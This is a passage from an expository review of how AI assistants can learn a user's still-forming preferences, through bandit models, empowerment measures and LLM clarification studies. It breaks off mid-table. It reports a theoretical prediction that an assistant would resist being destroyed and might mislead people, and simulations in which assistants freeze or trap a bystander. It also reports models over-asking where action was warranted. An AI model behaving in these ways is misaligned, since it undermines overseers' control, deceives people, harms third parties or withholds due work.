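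Exploration is therefore valuable to the observer as well as to the user. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) show in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that the error in estimating an option can shrink no faster than the square root of the number of times she tries it, so halving the error takes about four times as many tries. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) argue in *Learning from a Bandit Learner* that an observer who cannot see the rewards can infer only what she currently believes about the options, which may be wrong. Their method uses how likely she is to choose each option to infer how much better she thinks one is than another. It becomes unreliable once she nearly always picks the same option, because many different beliefs would produce that behaviour.

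The distinction between a user's beliefs and her taste matters most to an assistant in the first weeks. If she avoids a lively district after one bad night there, the assistant has learned that she expects to dislike it. It can't learn whether she would actually dislike it unless someone gets her to go back.

Recommender systems, which choose films or products to show people, can have difficulty learning a user's preferences because they often have data only on whether she accepts a suggestion. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who accepts anything that isn't clearly worse than something else she has tried. She may accept a suggestion only out of curiosity, so a rejection is more informative. For a typical user in this model, cutting the system's chance of error from 10% to 1% takes about ten times as many recommendations,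 compared with about twice as many if the system could measure her actual enjoyment.

Early bias can also reinforce itself. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happens when a system shows mostly one kind of item. The user learns mostly about that kind, and her choices then confirm the system's bias. The paper's method still finds what suits her, but it takes longer if she learns slowly. If she never learns, the method's regret per round never falls to zero.

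### Advice that people could ignore

The simulated users had no say in what the assistant booked. Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, tested assistants that only gave advice, using 52 real people. Each person played six slot machines for 30 rounds at a time, alone and with each of four advisers. In the advised rounds, players first said which machine they wanted, then saw the adviser's suggestion, and then chose freely. The advisers could see the winnings, unlike the assistant in Chan's model.

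People playing alone had an average regret of 23. The best adviser, which explored at first and then less as the end approached, had a regret of 22 by itself. People who played with it did better than either did alone. A second adviser was only one point worse than the best by itself, but people who played with it did six points worse than the best adviser's partners. A third, which hardly explored, was 13 points worse than the second by itself, but people did about as well with it as with the second. How well an adviser played by itself was therefore a poor guide to how much it helped people.

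People switched to the adviser's suggestion immediately only about 4% of the time, but the suggestions influenced their later choices. People playing alone took an average of 5.4 rounds to reach a machine that the best adviser would have suggested, while people who saw that adviser's suggestions took fewer than two. An assistant that counted only immediate acceptances would conclude that the user was ignoring it.

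The best adviser also depended on the person. Of the 21 people who explored early and then settled, 57% scored best with the adviser that did the same. Of the 31 who kept sampling at a steady rate, 39% scored best with the adviser that hardly explored, and only 16% with the one that was best overall. Pandya and colleagues sorted people into these groups by hand after seeing how they played, so the match between style and adviser needs to be tested again. As in the fruit experiment, players also learned exactly how much they had won, while someone spending a week in a new district gets no such exact feedback.

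An assistant can also help by offering fewer options. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), 1,600 people played a game about fighting wildfires in which an AI system narrowed the available actions and left the final choice to the player. Together, player and system scored higher than the system alone or the average player alone. But the players knew what they were trying to achieve. When a user doesn't, the assistant may remove an option she needs to try.

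Too much advice can stop the assistant from learning as well. Komiyama and Noda (2021), in *Deviation-Based Learning*, show that if a system always recommends something, people start to follow it blindly and their choices no longer reveal what they know. The system and its users both do better if it makes no recommendation when the options look about equally good. An assistant unsure between two districts could therefore describe both and say it has no favourite.

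### Learning before an irreversible choice

In the assistive bandit, every option is available again in the next round, so a mistake affects only one round. The off-switch game includes an irreversible act, but the user knows from the start whether she wants it. A user deciding whether to sign a lease does not yet know her preferences, and signing will end most of her chances to learn them. Recent assistance games do not combine these two problems either, because in both *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) and the repeated games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the person already knows what she wants.

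The joint model outlined here is a synthesis of the two and does not come from any of these papers. It has to keep track of three things:

- what the user believes about her own taste, which changes when she tries something;
- what the assistant believes, both about her taste and about what she has learned so far;
- which options are left, and which of them each step would close.

The assistant can't observe the user's beliefs, so it has to include them among the things it is uncertain about. Let b be its probabilities for every combination of a taste she might have and a belief she might hold, and let M be the menu that is left. The value of the situation is then

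V(b, M) = maxₘ { E[reward from m] + E[V(b′, M′)] }

Here m is the assistant's next move, such as running a trial, asking a question, leaving the decision to her, or signing. After the move, the assistant's beliefs are b′ and the remaining menu is M′. The bandit is the special case in which the menu never shrinks. In the off-switch game, the user's beliefs are correct from the start.

Take the earlier lease, with its 0.6 chance of being worth +10 and 0.4 chance of being worth −12. Signing now is worth 1.2, and letting the user decide would be worth 6 if she knew her taste. Suppose a trial costs 1, has a chance q of showing her whether the lease suits her, and leaves the lease available with a chance s. If the trial shows her nothing, she signs on the original odds. A trial followed by her own decision is worth

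s · [6q + 1.2(1 − q)] − 1

With q at 0.5 and s at 0.9, this is 2.24, so the trial is better than signing now. If the lease has only an even chance of surviving the trial, the value falls to 0.8. If the lease is fairly safe but the trial has only a 10% chance of teaching her anything, it falls to about 0.5. In both cases signing at once is better. The assistant therefore needs to track both how much she is likely to learn and whether her options will still be available afterward.

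The assistant also needs to know whether the trial taught her anything. Suppose q is 0.5 and she says yes afterwards. She may have found that the flat suits her, or she may have learned nothing and still think it's a good bet. The chance that she learned nothing is 0.5/0.8, or about 63%. If she says no, the assistant can tell that she learned something, because she refuses only if she has found that the flat is wrong for her.

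A second trial on the same terms would be worth 2.24 to a user who is still guessing, compared with 1.2 for signing. To a user who already knows that she likes the flat, it would be worth 8 instead of 10, because the trial costs 1 and she might lose the lease. If the assistant gave a second trial to everyone who said yes, they would be about 0.1 worse off on average than if they had all signed. If it gave one only to those who were still guessing, the average for the whole group would rise by 0.65. The user knows whether she is still guessing, so the assistant should let her answer "I can't tell yet" as well as yes or no.

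*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) is a partial precedent for planning in this way. It gave a robot a model of how a person learns and let the robot plan around her changing beliefs. In one study, ten participants controlled a robot arm better when it exaggerated its quirks at first to teach them how it moved. An assistant helping someone find her taste has no such answer to teach, whereas the robot knew how it moved, and the simulations of people's goals and preferences assumed that the robot knew best.

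The joint model would also be hard to solve. Chan recalls that exact methods already struggled with the bandit, because the assistant needs probabilities over the user's own probabilities. A shrinking set of options makes the problem larger still. The calculation is short enough to do by hand for one lease and one trial, but with forty flats that come and go, an assistant would have to approximate. It could start by recording for each district whether she has lived there, what she said afterwards, and how long the flats usually stay on the market.

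## Keeping options open without knowing the goal

Even for one lease and one trial, the joint model needs probabilities for the user's tastes and for her own beliefs about them. Some researchers propose leaving out both sets of probabilities. An assistant that has no idea which district suits her can still expand what she can do, for instance by finding a lease with a break clause, which will help her wherever she ends up. Turning this into a rule requires a way to measure what a person can do.

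### Rooms, doors and bits

Empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions can influence which future states come about. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. It uses mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. If A is what a person does and S is the state some steps later, then

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about where she will end up, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what she did. Empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S) over all the ways she might choose her actions.

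Suppose the user stands in a hall with doors to a kitchen, a study and a bedroom. She can enter any room or stay where she is, so her empowerment over one step is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If someone locks the study and the bedroom, her empowerment falls to 1 bit. An assistant can restore the 2 bits by unlocking them, without knowing which room she wants. But if a moving floor carried her to one of the four places at random, whatever she did, her empowerment would be zero, even though she could end up in any of them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people locked in separate rooms. The one with a key has more empowerment, even if she chooses to stay in.

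The maximum is hard to compute in realistic settings, so recent work mostly uses effective empowerment, the mutual information given how the person actually behaves. With every door open, a user who goes to the kitchen nine times in ten and to the study otherwise has about 0.47 bits of effective empowerment. If she always goes to the kitchen, she has zero. Effective empowerment is therefore low whenever her next step is easy to predict.

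### Ten flats or two

When each action leads to a different place for certain, empowerment depends only on how many places a person can reach. Economists had already studied counting as a measure of freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible conditions lead to it:

- All menus with a single item offer the same freedom, because they offer no choice.
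- A menu of two items offers more freedom than either item alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

A menu of flats a and b, for example, offers as much freedom as a menu of flats c and d. Flat a alone offers as much freedom as flat c alone, so adding b to each shows that {a, b} and {b, c} offer equal freedom. Flat b alone offers as much freedom as flat d alone, so adding c to each shows that {b, c} and {c, d} offer equal freedom. The menus {a, b} and {c, d} therefore offer equal freedom too. The same steps work for longer menus of equal length, and the second condition makes every extra item an improvement, so a menu with more items always offers more freedom. Pattanaik and Xu called this principle "naive".

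Suppose one menu has ten nearly identical flats in a quiet block, and another has one quiet flat and one lively flat. The table uses the figures from the lease calculation, including the 0.6 chance that quiet suits the user.

| Menu | Empowerment | Monthly value if quiet suits her | Monthly value if lively suits her | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quiet flats | 3.3 bits | 10 | 4 | 7.6 |
| One quiet, one lively | 1 bit | 10 | 10 | 10 |

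Counting favours the ten flats. Weighting each menu by the tastes she might have, as Kreps's representation does, favours the two.

Counting options works better when nobody knows anything about a person's tastes. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, show that if every ranking of the options is equally likely, a person with a longer menu can expect to get something she ranks higher. If the city had only twelve flats, a menu of ten would include her favourite 83% of the time and a menu of two 17% of the time. But a user who likes one flat in a block will probably like the other nine, so not all rankings are equally likely.

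Pattanaik and Xu illustrated this problem with the example of adding a red car to a menu that already has a blue one. Basteck and Lojkine propose counting two options as one if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference she might have. The ten flats then count as one. But if she might care that one of them has a bigger window, that flat counts as a separate option, just as the lively flat does. With Kreps's method, the window would add only what it is worth to her.

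Amartya Sen objected to the first condition. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) quotes his example of a man who wants to walk home. Sen argued that it would be absurd to say the man has as much freedom when he may only hop on one leg as when he may only walk. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed that an option should add freedom only if some reasonable person in his position would prefer it to everything else on the menu. Under their proposal, having both options offers no more freedom than walking alone but more than hopping alone, so walking alone must offer more freedom than hopping alone. This conflicts with the first condition, because each is a menu of one. A measure that ignores useless options therefore has to include some judgement about what people want, which an assistant without a goal was supposed to avoid.

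### Stopping where the user has to decide

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies empowerment to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often start well and then write functions the programmer did not want. She accepts a large block, then spends time repairing the part that depends on a wrong assumption. Asking her questions would avoid this but interrupt her work.

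Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to write what is predictable and then stop. If anyone could guess the next line, writing it gives the programmer little influence over the program, so she loses little by leaving it to the assistant. The training has four steps:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model that sees only the code before the cut estimate how likely the code after it is, piece by piece.
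3. Keep the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to produce that stretch and stop.

Nobody has to rate the suggestions or tell the assistant what the program is for. Ellis and colleagues used 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution written by a language model, although the method is meant for text written by people.

They first tested Empower with a simulated programmer on 554 problems. With each of three language models as the assistant, it led to more correct programs than untrained assistants, some limited to 10 or 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion, and assistants trained on stretches of fixed or random length. On average, the success rate was 192% higher than with an assistant trained on stretches chosen without regard to predictability. For two of the three models, the programmer accepted suggestions from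 the untrained assistant with the 10-token limit about as often as Empower's, but completed fewer programs correctly.

Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained assistant with a 20-token limit for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
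| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using Empower more. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, a margin that could easily be chance. The untrained assistant's suggestions were nearly twice as long, so people may simply have preferred shorter ones. In the simulation, a stretch had to have a total probability of at least about 80%. Ellis and colleagues lowered this threshold to about 6% for the test with people after a pilot study, so the version people liked was much more likely to guess.

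The participants also knew what their programs had to do. For a user who is still learning what she likes, predictability is a poor guide to which decisions to leave to her. An assistant filling in her rental application could safely fill in her name and employer and leave "preferred area" to her. But if 95% of newcomers with her history chose quiet districts, an assistant with the 80% threshold would write "quiet". It would stop to ask how she heard about the letting agency, because it couldn't predict the answer. The assistant needs to consider how much a decision matters to her as well as how predictable it is.

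### Power as goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, argue that empowerment measures influence, whereas power also means being able to achieve goals. In their proposal, a goal is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in. For each possible goal g, the assistant estimates C(g), the probability that she would reach it if she wanted to, reduced for any delay. Her power is

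power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum covers every goal she might have, so the assistant doesn't need to know which ones she has. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 (Heitzig and Potham suggest 2), which gives more weight to goals she can rely on reaching. If she is certain to get whichever of two flats she wants, her power is 1 bit. If there are four flats and each landlord has a 50% chance of accepting her, her power is log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

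C(g) also allows for mistakes. Empowerment assumes that a person makes perfect use of her options, so an assistant that maximises it would show her every flat in the city. Suppose instead that she is less likely to pick the flat she wants from a longer list. The table is based on Heitzig and Potham's model of imperfect choice for a user who picks correctly from a list of two 88% of the time.

| Flats on the shortlist | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Empowerment | Power |
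|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.0 bits | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 2.6 bits | 1.09 bits |
| 12 | 40% | 3.6 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 40 | 16% | 5.3 bits | 0.02 bits |

An assistant that maximised her power would show her about six.

Mistakes also give the assistant a reason to ask for confirmation. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and loses 1% of a goal's value with each step of delay. If the assistant obeys at once, C(g) is 0.89. Asking her once to confirm raises it to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly.

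Some of the other predicted behaviour is less welcome. The assistant would usually let people pause it, but would probably stop them from destroying it, because they would lose its help for good. It might also mislead people about each other if that helped them coordinate. All these predictions come from small theoretical models and informal argument, and the paper reports no experiments.

### Unwanted options and unsigned leases

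Heitzig and Potham's sum gives the goal of living in a damp basement as much weight as the goal of living in a quiet flat. They suggest a compromise with assistance games, in which the assistant starts without knowing a person's goals and gives more weight to the more likely ones as it learns. The sum then resembles Kreps's, and the basement soon stops counting. But if the assistant wrongly concludes that the user dislikes the lively district because she turned down two flats there, it will stop protecting that option before she has tried it. It should therefore be slow to reduce the weight of tastes she has had no chance to test.

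An unwanted option like the basement adds nothing even on the view that choosing is valuable in itself. Barberà and colleagues trace this view to John Stuart Mill's argument that people develop their faculties by choosing. They add that the choice must be significant, which a choice between a good apple and a rotten one is not.

A more serious objection is that an assistant that only widens options has no reason to let the user sign a lease, because empowerment doesn't measure how good each place is to live in. In neutral lodging, she can still choose either district, so her empowerment is 1 bit, and signing for a year reduces it to zero. Yet in the lease calculation, a whole year in neutral lodging is worth 72, compared with 91.2 for signing in the quiet district at once.

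One reply is that commitments create options too. With a permanent address, the user can register with a local doctor, join a choir and buy a desk. Signing may reduce her empowerment this week but increase it over the year, so the assistant's advice would depend on how far ahead it looked. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the assistant looked only three steps ahead.

Heitzig and Potham's measure gives a better answer, because a goal counts only if she can reach it, and counts for less the longer it takes. If she might want to be settled in the quiet district by November, an assistant that never helped her sign would get no credit for that goal. So their assistant eventually does what she asks. It would also make binding promises about its behaviour, since she can plan better if she can predict what it will do. But it has no reason to tell her she has looked at enough flats and should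 choose one.

Temptation is also a problem for these measures. If the user asks the assistant to block bar listings before her exam, empowerment counts the block only as a loss. Heitzig and Potham's measure can also count her better chance of passing, if the assistant's model of her includes temptation. But it still counts every evening at the bar as a goal she can no longer reach, and it gives the assistant no reason to care more about the exam than about those evenings.

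### Other people's options

When flats are scarce, keeping more options open for one person can leave fewer for another. Yang and colleagues tested this in a simulated five-by-five grid, where an assistant moved boxes that could block a user or a bystander. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment and others to infer her goal and help her reach it. The table gives the share of random layouts in which the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

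| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer her goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants trained to empower the user did less harm than the goal-inferring ones, although the differences in the first two rows could be chance. The problem is therefore not unique to empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to prevent them. The empowerment assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to intervene. Assistants could also do harm by doing nothing. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because moving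 it would not have helped the user.

These rates count any loss, however small, and three figures in a tiny grid get in each other's way more than people in a city usually do. A tight rental market may be more like the grid.

In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 106 layouts where the ordinary empowering assistant had harmed the bystander. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached her own goals less often. They note that the method does not determine how much weight each person should get.

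Heitzig and Potham give more weight to whoever has the least power. In a simple version of their formula, the assistant tries to minimise the sum of 1/k over everyone affected, where k is the number of flats each person can be sure of getting. If the user and another renter can each choose between two flats, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the assistant secures one of the other renter's flats for the user, the sum rises to 1/3 + 1. Even if the user gained a hundred flats, the sum would stay above 1, so nothing she gained could justify leaving the other renter with only one flat. A user who is paying for the assistant may not want it to give other renters so much weight.

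In the housing example, her interests and those of other renters may conflict very little. An assistant that only counted options would put down holding deposits on all ten flats in the quiet block. One that weighted options by what she might turn out to like would hold one quiet flat and one lively one, leaving the other nine quiet flats for other renters.

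## Ask, show, try or commit: how language-model assistants decide

An assistant that is holding a quiet flat and a lively one for a user still has to find out which she should keep. Asking her is the easiest way to try, and much of the recent research on language-model assistants is about when to ask. But a question is useful only if the user knows the answer and it could change what the assistant does.

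### What a question is worth

The value of information is how much better the assistant can expect the final choice to be with an answer than without it:

value of information = E[ maxₐ E(U(a) | y) ] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here y is the answer, a is an action the assistant could take, and U(a) is what that action is worth to the user. This is the option-value formula again, with an answer in place of a delay.

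In the lease calculation, a month is worth 10 in the district that suits the user and 4 in the other, and there is a 0.6 chance that the quiet district suits her. Signing for the quiet district now is worth 91.2 over the year. If the assistant first asks which district she would prefer, and she predicts her own taste correctly 70% of the time, the chance that her chosen district suits her is 0.78 if she answers "quiet" and 0.61 if she answers "lively". The assistant should therefore follow her answer either way, which makes the year worth 12 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4) = 98.4, or 7.2 more than signing without asking.

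If she is right only 60% of the time, an answer of "lively" makes the two districts equally likely to suit her. The assistant can do no better than to sign for the quiet district whatever she says, so asking the question gains nothing. The table compares questions of different quality with the one-month trial, assuming that the trial shows her which district suits her.

| What happens before the lease | Expected value of the year |
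|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.2 |
| She predicts her taste and is right 60% of the time | 91.2 |
| She predicts her taste and is right 70% of the time | 98.4 |
| She predicts her taste and is right 90% of the time | 112.8 |
| One-month trial of quiet | 114.6 |

Even if asking took no time or effort, a question would match the trial only if her answer were right 92.5% of the time. Questions work badly when tastes are unformed because the user is as uncertain as the assistant. Asking again doesn't help much, since she will probably give the same answer from the same mistaken belief about herself.

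An assistant that assumes she knows her taste will ask her rather than run a trial, because it expects a perfect answer, which would make the year worth 120. But her answer is a guess, and the assistant signs a lease based on it, which leaves her with 98.4 or less.

The guess is still useful for choosing which district to try first. If the assistant asks her and then books the trial where she suggests, the expected value rises from 114.6 to 115.2. Asking is worth only 0.6 before a trial, compared with 7.2 before a lease, because a wrong answer now puts her in the wrong district for one month instead of twelve. The assistant can also ask about past experiences, such as how she slept when the neighbours had a new baby. She can probably remember that, even though she may have no idea whether she would like the lively district.

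### Showing instead of asking

The assistant can show the user something and see how she reacts, which is a middle option between asking a question and running a trial. DiscoverLLM, a training method from Kim and colleagues, teaches language models to do this. In their example, a person wants an essay about a hard lesson in "a unique tone" but can't say what tone she means. Only after finding one draft too emotional and the next too distant does she realise that she wants something restrained that still reveals a lot about her.

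To train a model on such conversations, Kim and colleagues needed a simulated user whose wants they knew but who did not know them herself. They built her wants from a finished piece of work, such as a short story:

1. A language model lists the specific requirements that the story meets, such as "includes a tabby cat".
2. It makes the list vaguer in several stages, so that the cat becomes a pet and the pet becomes an animal.
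3. It arranges all the versions in a tree, with the vaguest at the top.

Another language model then plays the user. At the start she knows only a few of the vague wants near the top, and she can discover a specific want only after the vaguer one above it. She can mention only what she has discovered. If she knows only that she wants an animal in the story, she can't answer when the assistant asks what kind. If the assistant asks whether it should be a pet, or writes a draft with a dog in it, she recognises the idea and can ask for a pet from then on. Each related option that isn't quite right adds to a score. When the score passes a random threshold, she becomes vaguely aware of the want, and later she can state it.

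The model under training earns one point for every want it helps the user discover and loses up to one point for a long reply. Good drafts need no separate reward, because a draft that satisfies a want also reveals it.

Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them in five-turn conversations. The table gives the results for Qwen on creative writing. The first percentage excludes wants that either every model or no model helped the user discover. The second excludes only wants that no model satisfied.

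| Version of Qwen3-8B | Wants discovered | Wants satisfied | Tokens per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.2% | 30.4% | 3,410 |
| Original, told to help the user discover what she wants | 39.0% | 30.8% | 3,010 |
| DiscoverLLM | 45.2% | 33.7% | 2,050 |

The gains were similar in most of the other tests, though Llama gained nothing on technical writing. Even the best model satisfied only about a third of the wants on this list.

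Telling Llama to help the user discover her wants made it worse at doing so. In a drawing task, the share of wants discovered fell from 45.6% to 40.0%, because Llama mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated user couldn't answer. Given the same instruction, Qwen offered concrete options and improved. CollabLLM, an earlier version of Llama trained to ask follow-up questions, also did worse than the model it was built from in all three kinds of task.

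A model can also show too much. Kim and colleagues sorted Qwen's turns into those that opened up possibilities, by asking questions or offering several options, and those that worked on a single draft. The original model only revised one draft in 91% of the three-turn stretches they examined. A version trained only to imitate good conversations did the opposite in 43% of stretches, opening up possibilities without working on a single draft. The version that discovered the most wants mixed the two, because refining one option can reveal a more specific want that nobody could have reached from the vague one. An assistant looking for flats could likewise start with three very different ones, then look for variations on whichever one the user reacts to.

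Kim and colleagues also ran a study with 75 people, who each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the conversation at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original with the extra instruction. If the three groups were the same size, DiscoverLLM's lead over the original model was one person. DiscoverLLM's users were satisfied earlier in the conversation, and some said it had anticipated what they were thinking. Others found its options overwhelming or rather similar.

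A user can learn nearly everything about a draft of her essay by reading it, but a photograph of a street leaves out most of what matters at three in the morning. Suppose photographs and a recording of the street on a Friday night raised the user's accuracy about her own taste from 60% to 75%. The year would then be worth 102, which is a good gain for ten minutes of her time but still well below the value of the trial. Kim and colleagues also assume that the user's wants exist before the conversation begins.

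### Asking for today and asking for later

When the user does know the answer, the assistant still has to decide whether it is worth interrupting her. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant called REVOIR that estimates this at every turn. It works in three steps:

1. A language model proposes several readings of the request in plain English and scores how well each fits the conversation.
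2. For each question it might ask, REVOIR simulates the answers that users with those readings would give, updates the scores, and estimates how good its next action would be.
3. It asks only if that value, less the cost of reading and answering the question, is higher than the value of acting now.

A simpler approach is to ask whatever reduces uncertainty most, but reducing uncertainty doesn't always improve the choice. Suppose the assistant thinks the user is equally likely to prefer any of four wall colours. That is 2 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.97 bits about which district suits her. A method that only reduces uncertainty would ask about colour first, even if every flat on the list had white walls. Likewise, her 60% guess about the districts carries about 0.03 bits of information but has no value. In a test on ambiguous questions, methods based on uncertainty were about as accurate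 as REVOIR with GPT-5.4 mini, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

REVOIR did best in simulated cooking tasks, where each user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions asked about five times as many as REVOIR and satisfied 44% of preferences. An assistant that always asked scored about six points below REVOIR.

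Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also considered users who can correct the assistant after it acts. Acting then provides information too, so a question may add little. When they allowed corrections in the test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked fewer questions. Its total number of questions and corrections also fell, and was lower than every other method's. For the flat, this suggests that the assistant should draw up a shortlist without asking much first. The user can correct a shortlist in seconds by crossing off what she dislikes, which she can't do with a signed lease.

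More reasoning did not make ordinary models better at asking for clarification. GPT-5.4 mini asked very few clarifying questions once its reasoning effort rose above the lowest levels. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check whether it needed more information.

REVOIR has two weaknesses that matter for a user who is still discovering her preferences. It looks only one question ahead, so it can miss two questions that are useful only together. Its simulated users also answer from a definite reading of the request, so it would overrate questions to her in the way described above. REVOIR held up well in a test with an inattentive user, but that test doesn't cover her case, because an inattentive person knows what she wants and answers carelessly. To help her, it would also have to simulate answers such as "I don't know" and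 guesses that turn out to be wrong.

Some answers are worth little today and a good deal over a year. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, give the example of an assistant that books travel and doesn't know which seat a user prefers. Asking costs 0.15 in effort, and knowing the answer improves each booking by 0.05. At any single booking, asking loses 0.10, so an assistant that considers only the present task never asks, however many flights it books. Over four bookings, the answer is worth 0.20 and repays the question. Wang and colleagues therefore value a question by

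expected gain over all later tasks − cost of asking

where the cost includes both effort and the risk of disclosing something private.

The test used 180 simulated users, each with 27 attributes and a series of tasks such as booking hotels, buying gifts and arranging meetings. Of the missing preferences worth asking about over 20 tasks, 34.4% were worth it only because the answers could be used repeatedly. An assistant that judged each question by its value to the current task learned 5.1% of these preferences, while one that considered later tasks learned 80.3%.

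The effect on users was smaller than those figures suggest. Over ten tasks, looking ahead raised the average net benefit from 6.664 to 6.755, which was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests. Among the 120 users who had preferences of this kind, the gain over 20 tasks was larger and significant. A planner that knew the future learned only 44.9% of these preferences, so the assistant was probably still asking too much. Asking about everything was much worse, leaving users with a net benefit of 4.918, compared with 6.289 when the assistant never asked.

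Both methods are useful to someone moving to a new city. An assistant using REVOIR would ask whether she needs a lift before booking a viewing on the fifth floor. One that looks ahead would have reason to ask how far she is willing to walk in the evening, since the answer affects flats, restaurants and bus passes. But the simulated users in both studies have fixed preferences, and looking ahead is riskier when the user is guessing. Suppose a wrong answer about seats makes each booking worse by 0.05, and she is right 70% of the time. Her answer then improves a booking by only 0.02 on average, and it takes eight bookings instead of four to make the question worthwhile. If the assistant stores a wrong guess as a fact, it will also repeat the mistake in every later task. It should record whether she was speaking from experience, and ask again once she has some.

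### One flat for every taste

An assistant can sometimes act well without resolving its uncertainty. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, propose a rule with three cases:

- Act if at least one action is acceptable under every preference the user might still have.
- Ask if each possible preference has an acceptable action, but no action is acceptable under all of them.
- If no action meets the fixed requirements, propose the smallest permitted change to them. Li and colleagues call this relaxing.

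Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether a user looking for a flat would rather have a balcony or a bath. If the best flat on the list has both, the assistant can book a viewing without asking. If one good flat has a balcony and another has a bath, it should ask which she prefers. If every flat is over her budget, knowing that preference won't help, so it should ask whether she could pay £50 more or live two stops further out.

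The first case is close to domination in Kreps's theory, since a flat that is best under every taste she might have dominates the rest of the list. The value of information is then zero, because no answer she gave could change the choice.

When no single flat is best for every taste she might have, the rule and the value of information can lead to different decisions. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that she would prefer the second floor to the first, and the better floor is worth only 0.1 more a month. Even a perfect answer would be worth 0.012 over the year. Under the rule, the assistant would still ask, because the rule doesn't account for how likely each preference is or how much difference it makes.

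A larger problem for this user is that the rule excludes a trial if only the best action counts as acceptable. If quiet suits her, a month's trial of quiet gives her a year worth 117, and signing for quiet at once gives her 120. If lively suits her, the trial gives her 111, and signing for lively gives her 120. The trial is second best in both cases, but it is by far the best plan if she doesn't know which taste she has. Under the rule, the assistant would ask her, and she can't answer. If "acceptable" meant a year worth at least 110, the assistant would choose the trial, because only the trial reaches that figure under both tastes. The assistant could ask her what would be good enough, which she may find easier than predicting her taste.

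Li and colleagues tested language models on 4,320 problems about choosing apartments, scheduling meetings, allocating objects and matching people. The problems came in pairs that looked alike, but in one the model should act and in the other it should ask or relax. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time, and got both problems right in 85.6% of pairs. Nearly all its errors came from hesitating. It failed 303 of the 2,160 problems that called for action and 18 of the others. Claude Sonnet 5 also made most of its errors on problems that called for action, with 468 there and 83 on the rest.

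More detailed instructions made the models more accurate. When Li and colleagues spelled out exactly what each kind of response had to contain, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on a subset of the problems rose from 92.6% to 94.6%. When they also asked it to give evidence, such as the best choice under each possible preference, it rose to 97.6%. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.6% and then to 94.2%. Assistants therefore ask too much partly because of how designers word the task. A designer could require an assistant to write down what it would do after each possible answer, and to ask only if those actions differ.

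### Wants that appear halfway through

Li and colleagues' problems list every possibility in advance, but in longer tasks some of what a user wants comes out only as the assistant works. *ACCORD* (2026) tests this with 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks, in which a language model plays the user. The simulated user has four kinds of preference. She holds some from the start but doesn't mention them until the assistant asks. She is flexible about others. Some are impossible to meet, and she will accept a second choice once the assistant tells her they can't be met. The last kind are triggered preferences, which form only when the assistant mentions the relevant fact. For instance, a shopper for running shoes may never have heard of carbon-fibre plates but want them as soon as the assistant describes a shoe that has them.

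The table shows how well two of the five models satisfied each kind of preference, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Kind of preference | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shopping | Claude Sonnet 4.5, travel | GPT-5.1, shopping | GPT-5.1, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmentioned | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
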